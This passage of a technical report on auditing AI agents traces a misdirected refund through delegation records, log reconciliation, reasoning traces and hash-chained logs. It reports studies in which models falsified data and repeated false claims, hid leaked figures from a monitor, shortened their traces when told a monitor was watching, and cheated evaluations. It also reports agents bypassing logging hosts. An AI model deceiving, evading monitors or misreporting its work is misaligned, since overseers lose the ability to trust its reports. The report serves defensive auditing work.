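Putting the same run identifier on every entry still doesn't establish under whose authority the agent acted. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (Mishra and Sharad, 2026) gives an example in which one agent takes five actions for one user. The agent reads two documents, searches a chat channel, posts a draft there and writes a report. These actions look like one task when grouped by time, two when grouped by tool, and five when each has its own trace. The log is consistent with all three readings because none of its fields identifies the delegation, which is the grant of authority under which each action took place.

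A session identifier doesn't solve this, because subagents may open their own sessions, a retry may start a new session for the same task, and a flat identifier can't show that one agent passed authority to another. In two of the paper's three simulated workflows, the actions under a typical delegation were spread over 35 unconnected traces in one and 55 in the other. The simulation was a stress test, so real systems may be less fragmented.

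Mishra and Sharad propose a gateway between the agent and its tools. It gives each delegation an identifier, ties it to an authenticated person or service, and records any parent delegation. If a call arrives without this information, the gateway logs it as "unbound", so an investigator can tell a missing label from a missing log entry. A call that bypasses the gateway leaves no entry there.

For the refund, the log should keep these facts apart:

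| Fact | In the refund |
|---|---|
| Who asked | Customer 1107 |
| Who allowed the spending | The head of customer service, through the refund policy |
| Which agent acted | `shop-support` |
| Which credential it used | `support-agent-payments` |
| What the credential allowed | Refunds to any account in the payment system |

The customer could ask for a refund but could not release the shop's money. A log with a single "on behalf of" field would obscure this difference. The last row, which adds a new detail to the example, also shows a weakness that is easy to miss from the refund policy alone. The policy limited the amount of the refund, but nothing in the credential limited who could receive the money.

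Credentials often provide too little information about the agent. If every support run uses `support-agent-payments`, the payment system can't distinguish the runs. Agents on a person's own computer can be even harder to identify. *Ring-0 by Default* found that such agents have no identity of their own and act with the user's full authority, so another service's log may name only the user.

A click recorded by the agent's own interface is also limited evidence of approval, because it shows only that the interface recorded a click under someone's account. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes a firm whose policy requires a person to approve each external email with an attachment. For one email, the agent's log contains a confirmation from the chat window, but the log of the authorization server, a separate system that issues permissions, contains no permission for that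 recipient and attachment. If the server's log is complete, the email broke the policy despite the confirmation.

### A draft format for delegation records

*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) describes a way to record such chains across companies. It is an individual draft, not a standard, published through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. The September 2026 version expires in March 2027, and its field names are placeholders. The draft is useful as a list of what to record, but a company shouldn't expect other companies' software to support it.

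In one of the draft's examples, a user asks an agent for a cheap flight. That agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. Without linked records from all three agents, the user can't tell whose agent went wrong.

The draft proposes four types of record:

- *Interaction records* hold prompts, replies, approvals and refusals.
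- *Action records* describe an action at the point where it took effect.
- *Delegation records* name who passed authority to whom, what it covered and when it expires.
- *Authorization transition records* log each change in permissions, such as an approval or a withdrawal, so that an auditor can work out what was allowed at any moment.

Suppose the shop's agent had passed the refund to a second agent, run by the shop's payment company. A delegation record in the draft's style might look like this:

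```json
{
  "event_id": "del-0388-5",
  "trace_id": "run-0914-0388",
  "parent_id": "run-0914-0388/step-5",
  "timestamp": "2026-09-14T10:42:29Z",
  "type": "delegation",
  "delegator": {"type": "agent", "id": "shop-support"},
  "delegatee": {"type": "agent", "id": "provider-payouts"},
  "scope": ["refund.pay"],
  "constraints": {
    "order": 4821,
    "max_amount": "240.00 EUR",
    "payee": "customer 1107",
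    "expires_at": "2026-09-14T10:47:29Z"
  }
}
```

The draft's example limits only the scope and the expiry time. This report adds limits on the order, amount and payee, and the payee limit matters most. If the payment company enforced it, the company would see that customer 1107 does not own account 70-3318 and refuse the payment.

Zhao finds the same omission in a separate draft on agent identity, which an IETF working group has adopted. The draft's minimum audit fields include the requested action but not the details that determine its effect, such as the recipient, so a log could meet that minimum without showing who received the €240.

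The request can carry the chain. Many online services use OAuth, a standard in which a program presents a token stating what it may do. OAuth already has a field called `act`, which names the party acting for someone else and can nest earlier actors inside it. Kühlewind and Birkholz keep the cryptographic chain in this field and add a second, plainer chain for tracing, along with the run and parent identifiers. The receiving service then writes its own record from the request, regardless of what the agent reports. *Notarized Agents* (2026) also has the service sign a receipt.

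Identifiers passed between companies reveal details about the sender, such as how many steps a task took and who took part. The draft therefore suggests that a company send a meaningless code in place of its internal chain and keep the key to that code in its own audit store. An investigator would then need the cooperation of both companies. The draft also says that it does not solve the problem of a service that refuses to record what it did, or of companies that all collude.

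### Matching records in both directions

With shared identifiers in place, the shop can check its log against the payment system for a period such as one day. It looks for a logged tool call behind every payment, then for a payment behind every logged call. Zhao notes that the first check tests whether the log is complete, and the second tests whether the logged events happened.

| Mismatch | What may have happened | Where to look next |
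|---|---|---|
| A payment without a logged call | The log lost the entry; the agent used a route that the log doesn't cover; a person or another program used the same credential | Client details at the payment system; operating-system records |
| A logged call without a payment | The payment system refused it or never received it; the scaffold crashed after logging the call; the entry is false | Error replies; tool server's log; account balance |
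| One call, two payments | Software repeated the request after a delay | Request identifiers at the tool server |
| A call and a payment with different details | The scaffold or tool server changed the arguments; somebody edited a record; the matching paired the wrong entries | Model gateway's copy of the tool call |

A mismatch is a reason to investigate further, but it doesn't yet show that anyone did something wrong. In Zhao's example, a mail system shows four emails from an agent's account, but the agent's signed log has only three. The log may have dropped an entry, the agent may have sent the email by an unlogged route, or a person may have used the account. Zhao classifies that email as "undecidable" until another record identifies the sender.

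The comparison also needs enough detail on each side. An entry without its arguments, which Nian and colleagues would call covered but not recoverable, can't be matched to a particular payment. Checking only for the calls a task normally requires isn't enough either. *DFAH-Bench* (2026) deleted all the calls from 48 records of test runs, and a check for required tool names missed half of the deletions because the calls in those runs were optional.

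The misdirected refund would pass the two-way test because the log has a call to pay €240 to account 70-3318 and the payment system has the same payment. The test shows that the record is complete, but it doesn't check whether the agent paid the right account.

Actions that only read data are harder to check because they leave no side effect to compare with the log. The shop would have to compare its log with the access log of each database or file store, which may also have gaps. For example, the audit log of Microsoft 365 Copilot omitted some file accesses until Microsoft fixed the problem in August 2025, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218*. Datadog Security Labs also found that some administrative actions in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, produced no log entries although Microsoft's documentation listed them as logged. A team can check for such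 gaps by performing each type of action once in a trial account and looking for the entry.

### Sampling, and estimating what no log recorded

Software can match every payment if both systems store the same identifier. Where people have to compare the records by hand, they can check a random sample. Suppose that 1% of the payments are missing from the agent's log. Each randomly chosen payment then has a 99% chance of being in the log, and the chance that 300 of them all are is 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times:

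```
chance of finding no gap        = 0.99^300     ≈ 0.049
chance of finding at least one  = 1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.951
```

If 1% of payments are missing from the log, checking a sample of 300 payments finds at least one gap with about 95% probability, compared with 63% for a sample of 100. As a rule of thumb, the sample needed for 95% probability is three divided by the missing share, so a gap of 0.1% takes about 3,000 payments. A clean sample of 300 makes it unlikely that 1% or more of the log is missing, but it can't prove that the log is complete.

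The shop has to draw the sample from the payment system, since a payment missing from the agent's log can't appear in a sample of that log. It also has to choose payments at random from the whole period, because logging failures tend to come in bursts, and 300 consecutive payments from Monday morning won't reveal an outage on Tuesday. The shop should check its largest payments separately, however many it samples.

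Neither method finds an action that is missing from both records. Theodoro estimates the number of such actions with capture-recapture, a technique biologists use to count animals. Suppose the agent's logs contain 900 actions, a comparison of the shop's databases before and after the day shows 600, and 540 appear in both. The logs contain 540 of the 600 actions found in the databases, or 90%. If they also contain 90% of all actions, the true total is 900 ÷ 0.9 = 1,000. The two records together contain 960 different actions, so about 40 are in neither.

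In Theodoro's live test, the programs that forwarded the logs went down for 15 to 45 seconds, and on average 6.8% of actions were missing from every record. The method's estimated range contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs. Another 23 runs had technical faults, mostly in their timing, and counting them as failures gives 269 of 300. When the method used only the two logs that shared the outage, with no record of the final state, the range contained the true number in 10 of the 277 runs.

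The estimate is unreliable if the logs miss some kinds of action more often than others. In a simulation where losses were a fifth higher among actions that left no lasting change, the range contained the true number only 19% of the time, and the result showed no sign of the error. An agent that hides or skips its entries for one kind of action would cause the same problem. A team can therefore use the estimate to judge roughly how much its ordinary logging misses, but not to clear an agent it has reason to suspect.

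## Recording reasoning traces and judging what they show

Even a log that matches the payment system perfectly doesn't show why the agent chose account 70-3318. To find out, an investigator reads the text the model wrote while working on the refund. But three kinds of text are called "reasoning", and logs often don't distinguish between them.

### Trace, summary and explanation

A *raw reasoning trace* is the text the model itself generates during a run, before it answers or calls a tool. The model builds on this text as it continues, so the trace can influence its decisions. The trace is good evidence of what the model had put into words before a decision, such as an account number it had picked up or a misreading of a policy. It is weaker evidence of what caused the decision, because something the model never wrote down may have influenced the outcome.

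A *summary* is a shorter version of the trace that a second model writes on the provider's side. It shows roughly what the trace was about, but its details are less reliable. If a summary of the refund run doesn't mention the date on the note, the shop can't tell whether the model ignored the date or the summarizer left it out.

A *later explanation* is the answer a model gives when somebody asks it afterwards why it did something. The model writes this answer from whatever is in its input context by then, which may include the customer's complaint. The "confession" that an agent wrote after an incident at the software company PocketOS is an example. Such an answer can point an investigator to a passage they had missed, but it doesn't record how the decision came about.

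An agent's account of its work can be false. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September, describes a test by the evaluation company Apollo Research. In a simulated research task, the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. When testers asked follow-up questions, it sometimes repeated its false claims or withheld a correction.

Some of Anthropic's models may also write short progress updates between tool calls for the person watching the agent. According to Anthropic's documentation, *Thinking*, one display setting returns these updates in a form indistinguishable from summarized reasoning. A log should therefore include the display setting, or an investigator may mistake a progress update for the reason for a decision.

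### What a deployer can obtain

Recent hosted models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google return no readable reasoning by default. A company building an agent on one has to request a summary, and none of the three returns the raw text through its ordinary service. The table draws on OpenAI's and Anthropic's documentation from November 2026 and on Google's *Gemini thinking*, which covers the Gemini 2.5 and 3 models. It also uses OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, a guide to the company's open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines.

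| Model | Raw text | Readable summary | Encrypted block |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, hosted | No | On request | By default, if OpenAI isn't storing the response |
| Anthropic | No | On request for recent models; by default for some older ones | With every reasoning block |
| Google Gemini 2.5 and 3 | No | On request; may be empty | With every reasoning step |
| gpt-oss, open-weight | Yes, unless the request excludes it | Not needed | None |

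Access to reasoning has narrowed. According to *extended thinking*, an earlier version of Anthropic's documentation, Claude Sonnet 3.7 returned its full reasoning, and customers who needed the same from Claude 4 models could contact the sales team. Anthropic now states that no display setting returns the raw text. Asking the model to repeat its reasoning in the answer is not a reliable workaround, because several recent Claude models may refuse. OpenAI may require an organization to verify its identity before it can get summaries from the latest models, so a shop should arrange this before it needs the evidence.

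The providers say little about why they impose the restriction. Anthropic's documentation says it is meant to prevent misuse. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, a guide from the time of its o3 and o4-mini models, gives "safety" as the reason for showing only summaries. Google's documentation gives no reason. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes two concerns behind such policies: competitors could train their own models on the raw text (distillation), and a trace sometimes contains dangerous information that the model leaves out of its final answer.

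These reasons against giving every customer the raw text are much weaker when the reader is a vetted investigator, and Davies and Bearman want developers to give qualified outsiders access. As precedents, they note that several developers shared raw traces with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and that Google DeepMind has said it may grant similar access for specific checks. But both cases concern assessments of a model's general risks or capabilities, and neither gives an auditor a way to obtain the trace behind one misdirected refund.

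The encrypted block contains the full reasoning, which only the provider can decrypt. The scaffold normally returns the block with the next request so that the model can resume its earlier line of thought. The shop should store the block even though it can't read it, because if the provider keeps no copy, the block may be the only surviving version of the full trace. In principle, the provider could decrypt it for a court or an investigator, although none of the three companies offers such a service in its documentation.

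Providers also restrict how the blocks can be replayed. From GPT-6.2 onwards, OpenAI's service drops any reasoning that comes after an edited message. Recent Claude models run a similar check, which can make the request fail. Blocks from some Claude models work only in the account that produced them or one linked to it, and OpenAI removes reasoning that is moved to another organization. An outside investigator who wants to continue a run with its original reasoning may therefore have to work in the deployer's account.

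With an open-weight model, the deployer gets the raw reasoning text but has to save it straight away. OpenAI's guide tells developers to drop old reasoning from the input once the model has given a final answer, so a log built later from the remaining conversation would not include it.

The record of the payment on order 4821 had a single field called "reasoning". If the model is a hosted one, that field should be more specific:

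```json
"reasoning": {
  "form": "summary",
  "display_setting": "summarized",
  "text": "The note gives 70-3318 for refunds. The account is active and the amount is under the limit.",
  "encrypted_block": "blocks/run-0914-0388/step-5",
  "reasoning_tokens": 412
}
```

OpenAI and Google report how many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) a model used for reasoning. When the reasoning text field is empty, a count of zero shows that the model did no reasoning, while a count of, say, 412 shows that it reasoned but the log lacks the text.

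### How the hint experiment works

Faithfulness is the degree to which a trace reflects what in fact determined the model's output. Nobody can judge it just by reading, because an unfaithful trace can be perfectly sensible. Researchers therefore change something, observe the effect on the answer, and check whether the trace accounts for it. Davies and Bearman list three ways in which a trace can be unfaithful, each with its own test:

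| What goes wrong | How to test for it |
|---|---|
| The model settles on an answer, then writes a justification | Plant a cue that changes the answer and look for it in the trace |
| Writing helps the model compute, but the words don't describe the computation | Cut or alter the trace and see whether performance drops as expected |
| The exact wording carries hidden information | Reword the trace, keep its meaning, and see whether performance drops |

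No single test catches all of these, and Davies and Bearman found that none of the three leading developers publishes results from a full set.

The best-known test is the hint experiment. *Lie to Me* (2026) runs a large version of it with 498 questions, 12 models and six types of hint:

1. The model answers a question with no hint, and the researchers save its answer and trace.
2. It answers the same question with a hint added, such as a remark that someone thinks the answer is A.
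3. The hint counts as influential only if the model changed its answer, and changed it to the one the hint suggested.
4. For those cases alone, a classifier checks whether the trace acknowledges the hint.

This design gives 5,976 runs without a hint and 35,856 with one. The model switched to the suggested answer in 10,276 of the hinted runs, or 29%. If the trace from one of these runs never mentions the hint, it omits something that apparently changed the answer.

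Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* made the experiment widely known. When the hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of its traces, and DeepSeek's R1 did so in 39%. Both models are long out of date, so these figures don't show how often a current model would mention a hint.

Models answer with some randomness, so a model may have switched to the hinted answer by chance. One run with the hint and one without are not enough to distinguish chance from the hint's influence. This weakness in the method matters more to an investigator than the exact percentages.

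### When the model needs its reasoning

A well-known objection to hint experiments is that models can often answer the questions without any reasoning, so the trace may have played no part in reaching the answer. On a hard task, the argument goes, the model has to work things out in the trace, so its real reasons should be visible there. Emmons and colleagues made this case in 2025, with experiments in which models struggled to hide reasoning they needed.

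*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) tested that idea on hard classification tasks. In one, a model had to choose among ten thyroid conditions using a patient's details and laboratory values. The study used only cases where the model gave the correct diagnosis less than 1% of the time when made to answer immediately. The model therefore needed the reasoning in its trace to diagnose these cases correctly.

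The researchers then removed one detail from the description, such as the patient's sex, and compared how often the model got the diagnosis right with and without it. To keep chance from distorting the result, they sampled 1,000 traces under each condition to select the cases and another 1,000 to measure them.

Suppose the model is right 50% of the time with the detail and 40% without it. The detail then made a difference in at least 10 of every 50 correct answers. If the trace gives it as a reason in only 1% of correct answers, most of its influence is missing from the text:

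```
minimum share influenced  = (0.50 − 0.40) / 0.50 = 0.20
share that gives it as a reason                  = 0.01
monitorability score      = 0.01 / 0.20          = 0.05
```

A score of 1 would mean that the detail appears as a reason at least as often as it must have influenced the diagnosis. For the model Qwen3-8B, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct diagnoses, and a field labelled "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. Both details almost never appeared as reasons in the traces, so both scores were close to zero. Many traces repeated all the patient's details at the start, but Bürger and colleagues didn't count this as giving a reason. An investigator should be equally strict, because the note about account 70-3318 can appear in a trace's list of search results even if the model didn't rely on it.

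In a follow-up experiment on how the influence worked, the researchers took traces written without the detail, found the point where the model had settled on its answer, and inserted the detail there. Inserting the patient's sex moved the answer only about 7% as much as including it from the start, and inserting the thyroxine field moved it 14% as much. Both details had apparently shaped the reasoning along the way, though the reasoning didn't mention them as factors.

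The results come from harmless tasks and fairly small models, with at most 31 billion parameters, and a larger model might do better or worse. They show that a detail influenced a certain share of the answers, but Bürger and colleagues stress that their experiments can't determine whether it influenced any particular answer. An investigator with a single trace from a single run can determine even less, since no published faithfulness score can establish whether that trace left something out.

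### What 2026 models reveal to a monitor

Investigators rarely need to know every influence on an answer, so it may be enough that the trace lets someone recognize misbehaviour, a property researchers call monitorability. OpenAI measured monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, which GPT-6.2 Astra has since succeeded. After GPT-6 Astra performed a task, a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was asked whether a planted change had influenced the answer, which steps Astra had taken to solve a problem, or whether Astra had cheated. OpenAI then compared Sol's answers with the correct ones and scored Sol both for catching real cases and for avoiding false alarms.

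The monitor saw different parts of the record in different tests. This is how Astra compared with its predecessor:

| What the monitor saw, besides the input | Result for GPT-6 Astra against GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| Reasoning only | Worse at most trace lengths; the gap narrowed for longer traces |
| Actions and outputs only | Better |
| Reasoning, actions and outputs | Worse at most lengths |

Most of the decline in the first row came from shorter traces that omitted the evidence the monitor needed, including some nearly or completely empty ones. In two of the test environments, Astra's traces remained less informative even when they were long. A planted change shifted its answers, but the rationale in the trace appeared unrelated to the change. In one of these environments, which involved health questions and a patient's opinion, Astra's final answers acknowledged the opinion more often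 than its predecessor's did. The reply to the user can therefore contain a reason missing from the trace, so an investigator should read both.

The second row overstates Astra's improvement. In one test, both models leaked confidential figures by hiding them in a document. GPT-5.6 Sol concealed them in acrostics and image captions, while Astra put them in conspicuous encoded comments, which the monitor found more easily. OpenAI attributes Astra's better score to poorer hiding and says its intent to hide was no weaker.

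Astra can also control its reasoning traces when instructed to, much better than earlier models can. OpenAI tested this with instructions about the trace itself, such as to avoid certain keywords or write only in lowercase. For traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7%. A model that can do this could in principle write a misleading trace, though the ability doesn't show that it does so unprompted. In one evaluation, telling Astra that a monitor would read its reasoning made its traces disproportionately short. Developers should therefore be cautious about mentioning the audit log in an agent's instructions.

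OpenAI found no sign that Astra could conceal the reasoning for a hard task inside unrelated text, and most of OpenAI's evidence of evasion comes from tests in which Astra was asked to evade. In OpenAI's alignment tests, Astra was also more likely than its predecessor to respect security restrictions. The comparison should still worry anyone who relies on traces, because the newer model behaved better but left less evidence of its reasons.

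Other developers' results are mixed. Google DeepMind says Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its past models but still legible, and can control its reasoning no better than Gemini 3.1 Pro. Anthropic's audits still find some unfaithful reasoning, although less in more powerful models. Davies and Bearman, who collected these reports, note that each developer uses its own mostly private tests, so the results can't be ranked.

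In *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) gave models a tool for reporting their own misbehaviour as it happened. When its use was optional, the models reported themselves in about 16% of the cases that called for it. Even when pressed to use tools more, they never reported severe misbehaviour. An audit log can have a field for self-reports, but an empty field is very weak evidence that the agent behaved well.

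### The dispute over logging reasoning

Some argue that logs must include reasoning, because a record of actions alone doesn't show misread instructions or false assumptions. Suppose the trace for the refund had included the sentence "The account is active, so it belongs to this customer." No tool call or result would reveal that mistake. The shop would see a passed check followed by a payment, and might conclude that the check had malfunctioned.

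The evidence for this view is strong where intent is in question. Ezell and colleagues cite an OpenAI agent whose trace plainly showed a plan to cheat an evaluation by skipping tests of its code. OpenAI makes a similar point about models that underperform on purpose, since a deliberate failure looks much like an honest one from the actions alone. Its measurements also support logging in general, since monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than those that saw only actions, even with Astra's decline.

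Davies and Bearman also cite the hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They call it arguably the most significant publicly acknowledged case of AI agents acting without permission. OpenAI has said its system for monitoring reasoning would probably have caught the activity if it had been running. This is the company's own estimate about a hypothetical, so it is weaker evidence than the measurements.

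The other camp regards reasoning traces as unreliable, sensitive to keep, and no substitute for a record of actions. The concern about reliability is well founded, but most of the experiments found that traces left out a real influence, not that the reasons they gave were usually invented. A trace is therefore poor evidence that something had no influence, though it is better evidence that something may have had one.

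A reasoning trace can repeat a customer's personal data or contain the model's guesses about the customer. This sensitivity is a reason to restrict who can read traces and to delete them on time. If it were a reason not to keep traces at all, it would also be a reason not to keep input contexts, which contain the customer's messages in full.

Reasoning traces can't replace a record of actions. OpenAI found that for many kinds of severe misbehaviour, the actions alone were incriminating enough. The TraceElephant tests showed how much harder it is to find the decisive step without the inputs. The reader of a trace needs those inputs too. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites work by Algaba and colleagues in which traces and summaries helped a reader predict whether an answer was correct. The size of the benefit varied substantially with whether the reader could see the prompt and how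 capable the reader was.

Even a team that prioritizes logging inputs and actions should also log reasoning, in the fullest form its provider allows. On a hosted model, this means a summary and an encrypted block, which take up little space compared with the input contexts and provide the only direct evidence of a misunderstanding.

Ezell and colleagues describe research in which penalizing a model for writing about cheating taught it to hide the cheating rather than stop. A company that trains its own agent should therefore not use the logged traces to score it during training, or later traces may show no cheating even when the agent cheats.

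### Using a trace as a source of hypotheses

The sensible rule is to treat reasoning as a source of hypotheses, which the inputs, the actions and, where possible, a replay must then confirm. Suppose the model had written one of these two traces before it paid €240 to account 70-3318:

- *Trace A:* "The note gives 70-3318 for refunds. The account is active and the amount is under the limit."
- *Trace B:* "The return is confirmed and the amount is under the limit. The account is active, so the refund can go ahead."

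Trace A names the outdated note, which suggests that the model took the account number from it. To test this, the investigator searches step 5's input context for "70-3318". The number appears in the note from step 3 and in the account check at step 4, which the model made using that number, but not in the order record or the refund policy. The model could hardly have guessed a working account number, so the note must be the source.

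Trace B doesn't mention the note, but the same search for the source of the number in the tool call leads back to it. A hasty reader might instead look for the fault in the policy or the account check. Trace A saves the investigator some time but doesn't make the finding more certain.

Neither trace settles whether the model took the note's age into account. The note's date, 3 November 2025, was in the context, and the model may have weighed it without writing anything about it, as the models in Bürger and colleagues' experiments did with a patient's sex. This is where a replay helps. The investigator sets up a copy of the system with a dummy payment tool, so that no money moves, and reruns the agent with one thing changed at a time. The results might look like this, with invented numbers:

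| Change to the record | Runs that paid account 70-3318 |
|---|---|
| None | 19 of 20 |
| Note dated last week instead of ten months ago | 19 of 20 |
| Account check also returns "owner: customer 2963" | 1 of 20 |

The second row suggests that the date made little difference, and so that a shop could not rely on the model to notice stale notes. The third suggests that the model would have stopped if it had known who owned the account, which a reader could not have learned from either trace.

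The investigator has to restart each run directly after the changed result and let the model reason afresh. Pasting in the old reasoning from later steps would contaminate the test, and recent OpenAI and Claude models would drop or reject it anyway. The investigator also needs repeated runs to separate an effect from chance, and can't turn down the randomness on recent Claude models because they accept only the default temperature. Even many runs can show only what the agent tends to do under these conditions, and can't prove what happened inside the model on the morning of 14 September.

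Sometimes the trace and the rest of the record conflict. If a trace contained "The customer has confirmed this account" but the record had no message from the customer confirming it, the shop couldn't use the trace as proof of confirmation. It would have found a false assumption by the agent, and would next search the input context for its source.

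## Protecting the record from alteration

The tests in the refund case depend on the record being unchanged since the morning of 14 September. If someone has since changed the account number in step 5, every search and replay will start from the wrong number, and an ordinary log file won't show that it was changed.

### Who might change a log

An intruder who breaks into the shop's systems has a motive to remove the traces. The shop and the software firm may also have motives to alter the record. If customer 1107 sues over the €240, each company would look better if the record showed the other was at fault, and each may have staff who can edit the files. An agent that can write to its own log files might delete entries because of a planted instruction or an innocent request to free up disk space.

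The agent has only the credentials that the shop gave it, while an intruder may have stolen an administrator's. The operator owns the storage, the keys and the software that checks the log, so a defence that stops the agent may not stop the operator. For this reason, a draft submitted to the IETF argues that evidence for regulators, courts and insurers needs independent custody.

### Storage that the agent can only add to

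The first defence is to keep the log on a separate machine or cloud account and give the system running the agent a credential that can add entries but not edit, delete or read them. If a hijacked agent could read the log, it could leak other customers' messages.

*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) puts both the log and the permission checks on a host for which the agent has no credentials. Every tool call is supposed to pass through that host. In tests with two agent programs, however, the model used the program's built-in shell, file and web tools for a sensitive action, bypassing both the host and its log. A team that relies on such a host has to disable any tools that bypass it.

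Write-once storage also protects the record from people, because the storage service blocks any change or deletion until a set date. The shop should check who can lift this lock, since some services offer a weaker setting that a senior administrator can override.

A lock protects the stored copy, but investigators and courts usually work from an export. They need a way to check that the export matches the original log.

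### A hash chain with three records

SHA-256 is a function that turns data of any length into a 32-byte fingerprint, or hash. The same data always gives the same hash, and cryptographers designed the function so that nobody can feasibly find different data with the same one. In a hash chain, each hash also covers the previous hash:

```
h(i) = SHA-256( h(i−1) ‖ i ‖ record i )
```

The sign ‖ means "joined end to end", and *i* is the record's sequence number, written in a fixed number of bytes so that it can't run into the text beside it. The chain starts from an agreed value, such as 32 zero bytes. For the last three tool calls of the refund, with invented and shortened hashes, it looks like this:

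```
record 1   {"account":"70-3318","result":"active","tool":"check_account"}
h(1) = SHA-256( 0000… ‖ 1 ‖ record 1 ) = 5b1e…

record 2   {"account":"70-3318","amount":"240.00","tool":"pay_refund"}
h(2) = SHA-256( 5b1e… ‖ 2 ‖ record 2 ) = c07d…

record 3   {"order":4821,"status":"refunded","tool":"update_order"}
h(3) = SHA-256( c07d… ‖ 3 ‖ record 3 ) = 94fa…
```

Suppose someone changes the amount in record 2 from 240.00 to 24.00. An auditor recomputes each record's hash from the record and the previous record's stored hash, then compares the result with the record's own stored hash. Record 2 now hashes to 1d38… instead of c07d…, so it fails the check. Whoever made the change can replace the stored h(2) with 1d38…, but then record 3 fails, because its stored hash was computed from c07d….

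| What the editor does | Record 1 | Record 2 | Record 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes the amount | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Changes the amount and h(2) | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Changes the amount, h(2) and h(3) | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Deletes record 3 and its hash | Passes | Passes | No longer there |

The last two rows show that a chain with no outside support produces no error when an editor changes an entry and rewrites everything after it, or cuts off the end of the chain.

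A chain can also protect large texts stored elsewhere, such as the full input context, if their fingerprints are in the chain. The record for the payment step includes the fingerprint of its input context. To hide an edit to the stored note about account 70-3318, someone would have to change that fingerprint and then the rest of the chain.

Ojewale and colleagues built a small Python library on this design. It writes one JSON record per line, and its verifier recomputes the chain and reports the position of the first mismatch. A command-line tool adds people's approvals to the same chain, so changing an approval later breaks the chain. The paper describes the overhead as modest but gives no measurements. Recomputing the chain can also show whether anyone has truncated the log, as the paper suggests, but only if the auditor already knows how many records there should be or what the last hash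 was.

### Why the serialisation must not vary

A hash is computed from a record's exact bytes, and the same record can be stored as different bytes. One program may write the amount before the account, or add a space after each colon. A database may return 240.00 as 240. These differences change the hash without changing the record's meaning, so they would look like tampering to an auditor.

The team therefore has to fix one serialisation, an exact way of turning a record into bytes. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a proposed log format, allows only a published scheme for JSON that sorts the fields and removes spaces. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) avoids JSON for this purpose because of its problems with decimal numbers, field order and accented characters, and uses a compact binary format with strict rules. Whichever format a team picks, it is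 prudent to store amounts of money as text and to keep the exact bytes that were hashed.

### What an intact chain leaves open

A hash chain shows that nobody has changed the records since their hashes were computed, provided nobody rebuilt the chain. It doesn't show that the records were true when they were written. Dai and colleagues tested this on Aider, a programming agent, by adding a hash chain to its record and making it log its activity inaccurately. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

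An intact chain also doesn't prove that the log is complete, so the shop still has to compare its log with the payment system's. Zhao proves this more generally under a simple model. Suppose a company could have left a forbidden action out of its log without changing any independent record. Then no signature, hash chain or outside checkpoint of the company's own entries can establish a claim such as "a person approved every payment". Zhao advises buyers who are promised "tamper-proof logs" to ask which record the agent does not write.

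Cryptography can help protect against someone rebuilding the hash chain. *Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026), an article on an open-source logging tool, describes how an operator could delete a day's embarrassing entries and recompute every later hash to make the file consistent again. This takes a computer very little time.

### Signatures, outside witnesses and Merkle trees

A digital signature makes it harder to rebuild the hash chain. The recorder signs each hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If the private key is on a separate recorder, neither the agent nor an intruder on the agent's machine can sign a rewritten chain. But whoever controls the key still can, including an organization that runs its own recorder. A signature identifies the key used to sign a record, but it can't show that the key's owner signed only one version.

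Someone other than the owner must hold part of the evidence to protect the record against changes by the owner. In a practice called anchoring, the operator sends the latest hash to an outside party at regular intervals. Zorz describes a witness that stores only the count of records and the latest hash. If the shop had deposited h(3) = 94fa… on 14 September, the deposit would expose a rebuilt chain that ended in any other value, or a chain with only two records.

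The witness can be a customer, an auditor, a timestamping service or a public blockchain. *Mandato (2026)* proposes timestamps from a provider with a special status under EU law, which would give the deposited checkpoints a legal presumption of integrity. That could avoid a court dispute over whether a checkpoint is genuine, but it wouldn't show that the record was accurate in the first place.

Anchoring has limits of its own:

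- Anyone who controls the log can still rewrite what came after the last deposit. If the shop deposits a hash every hour on the hour, it has about 17 minutes to alter the 10:42 refund unnoticed.
- An operator can delay a deposit, so the witness has to notice when one is late.
- A hash can't restore a deleted record. It can prove that a log existed, but someone needs a copy of the log to find out what was in it.

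With a plain chain, checking one record against a deposited hash takes every later record up to that deposit. The shop might have to hand over thousands of other customers' records to prove a single refund. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs. For four records:

```
a    = SHA-256( hash of record 1 ‖ hash of record 2 )
b    = SHA-256( hash of record 3 ‖ hash of record 4 )
root = SHA-256( a ‖ b )
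```

The shop deposits the root. To prove later that record 3 was in the log, it hands over record 3, the hash of record 4, and *a*. The auditor computes *b*, then the root, and compares the result with the deposited value. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. Since 2 to the power of 20 is slightly over a million, a proof for one record in a million takes about 20 hashes of 32 bytes, or 640 bytes.

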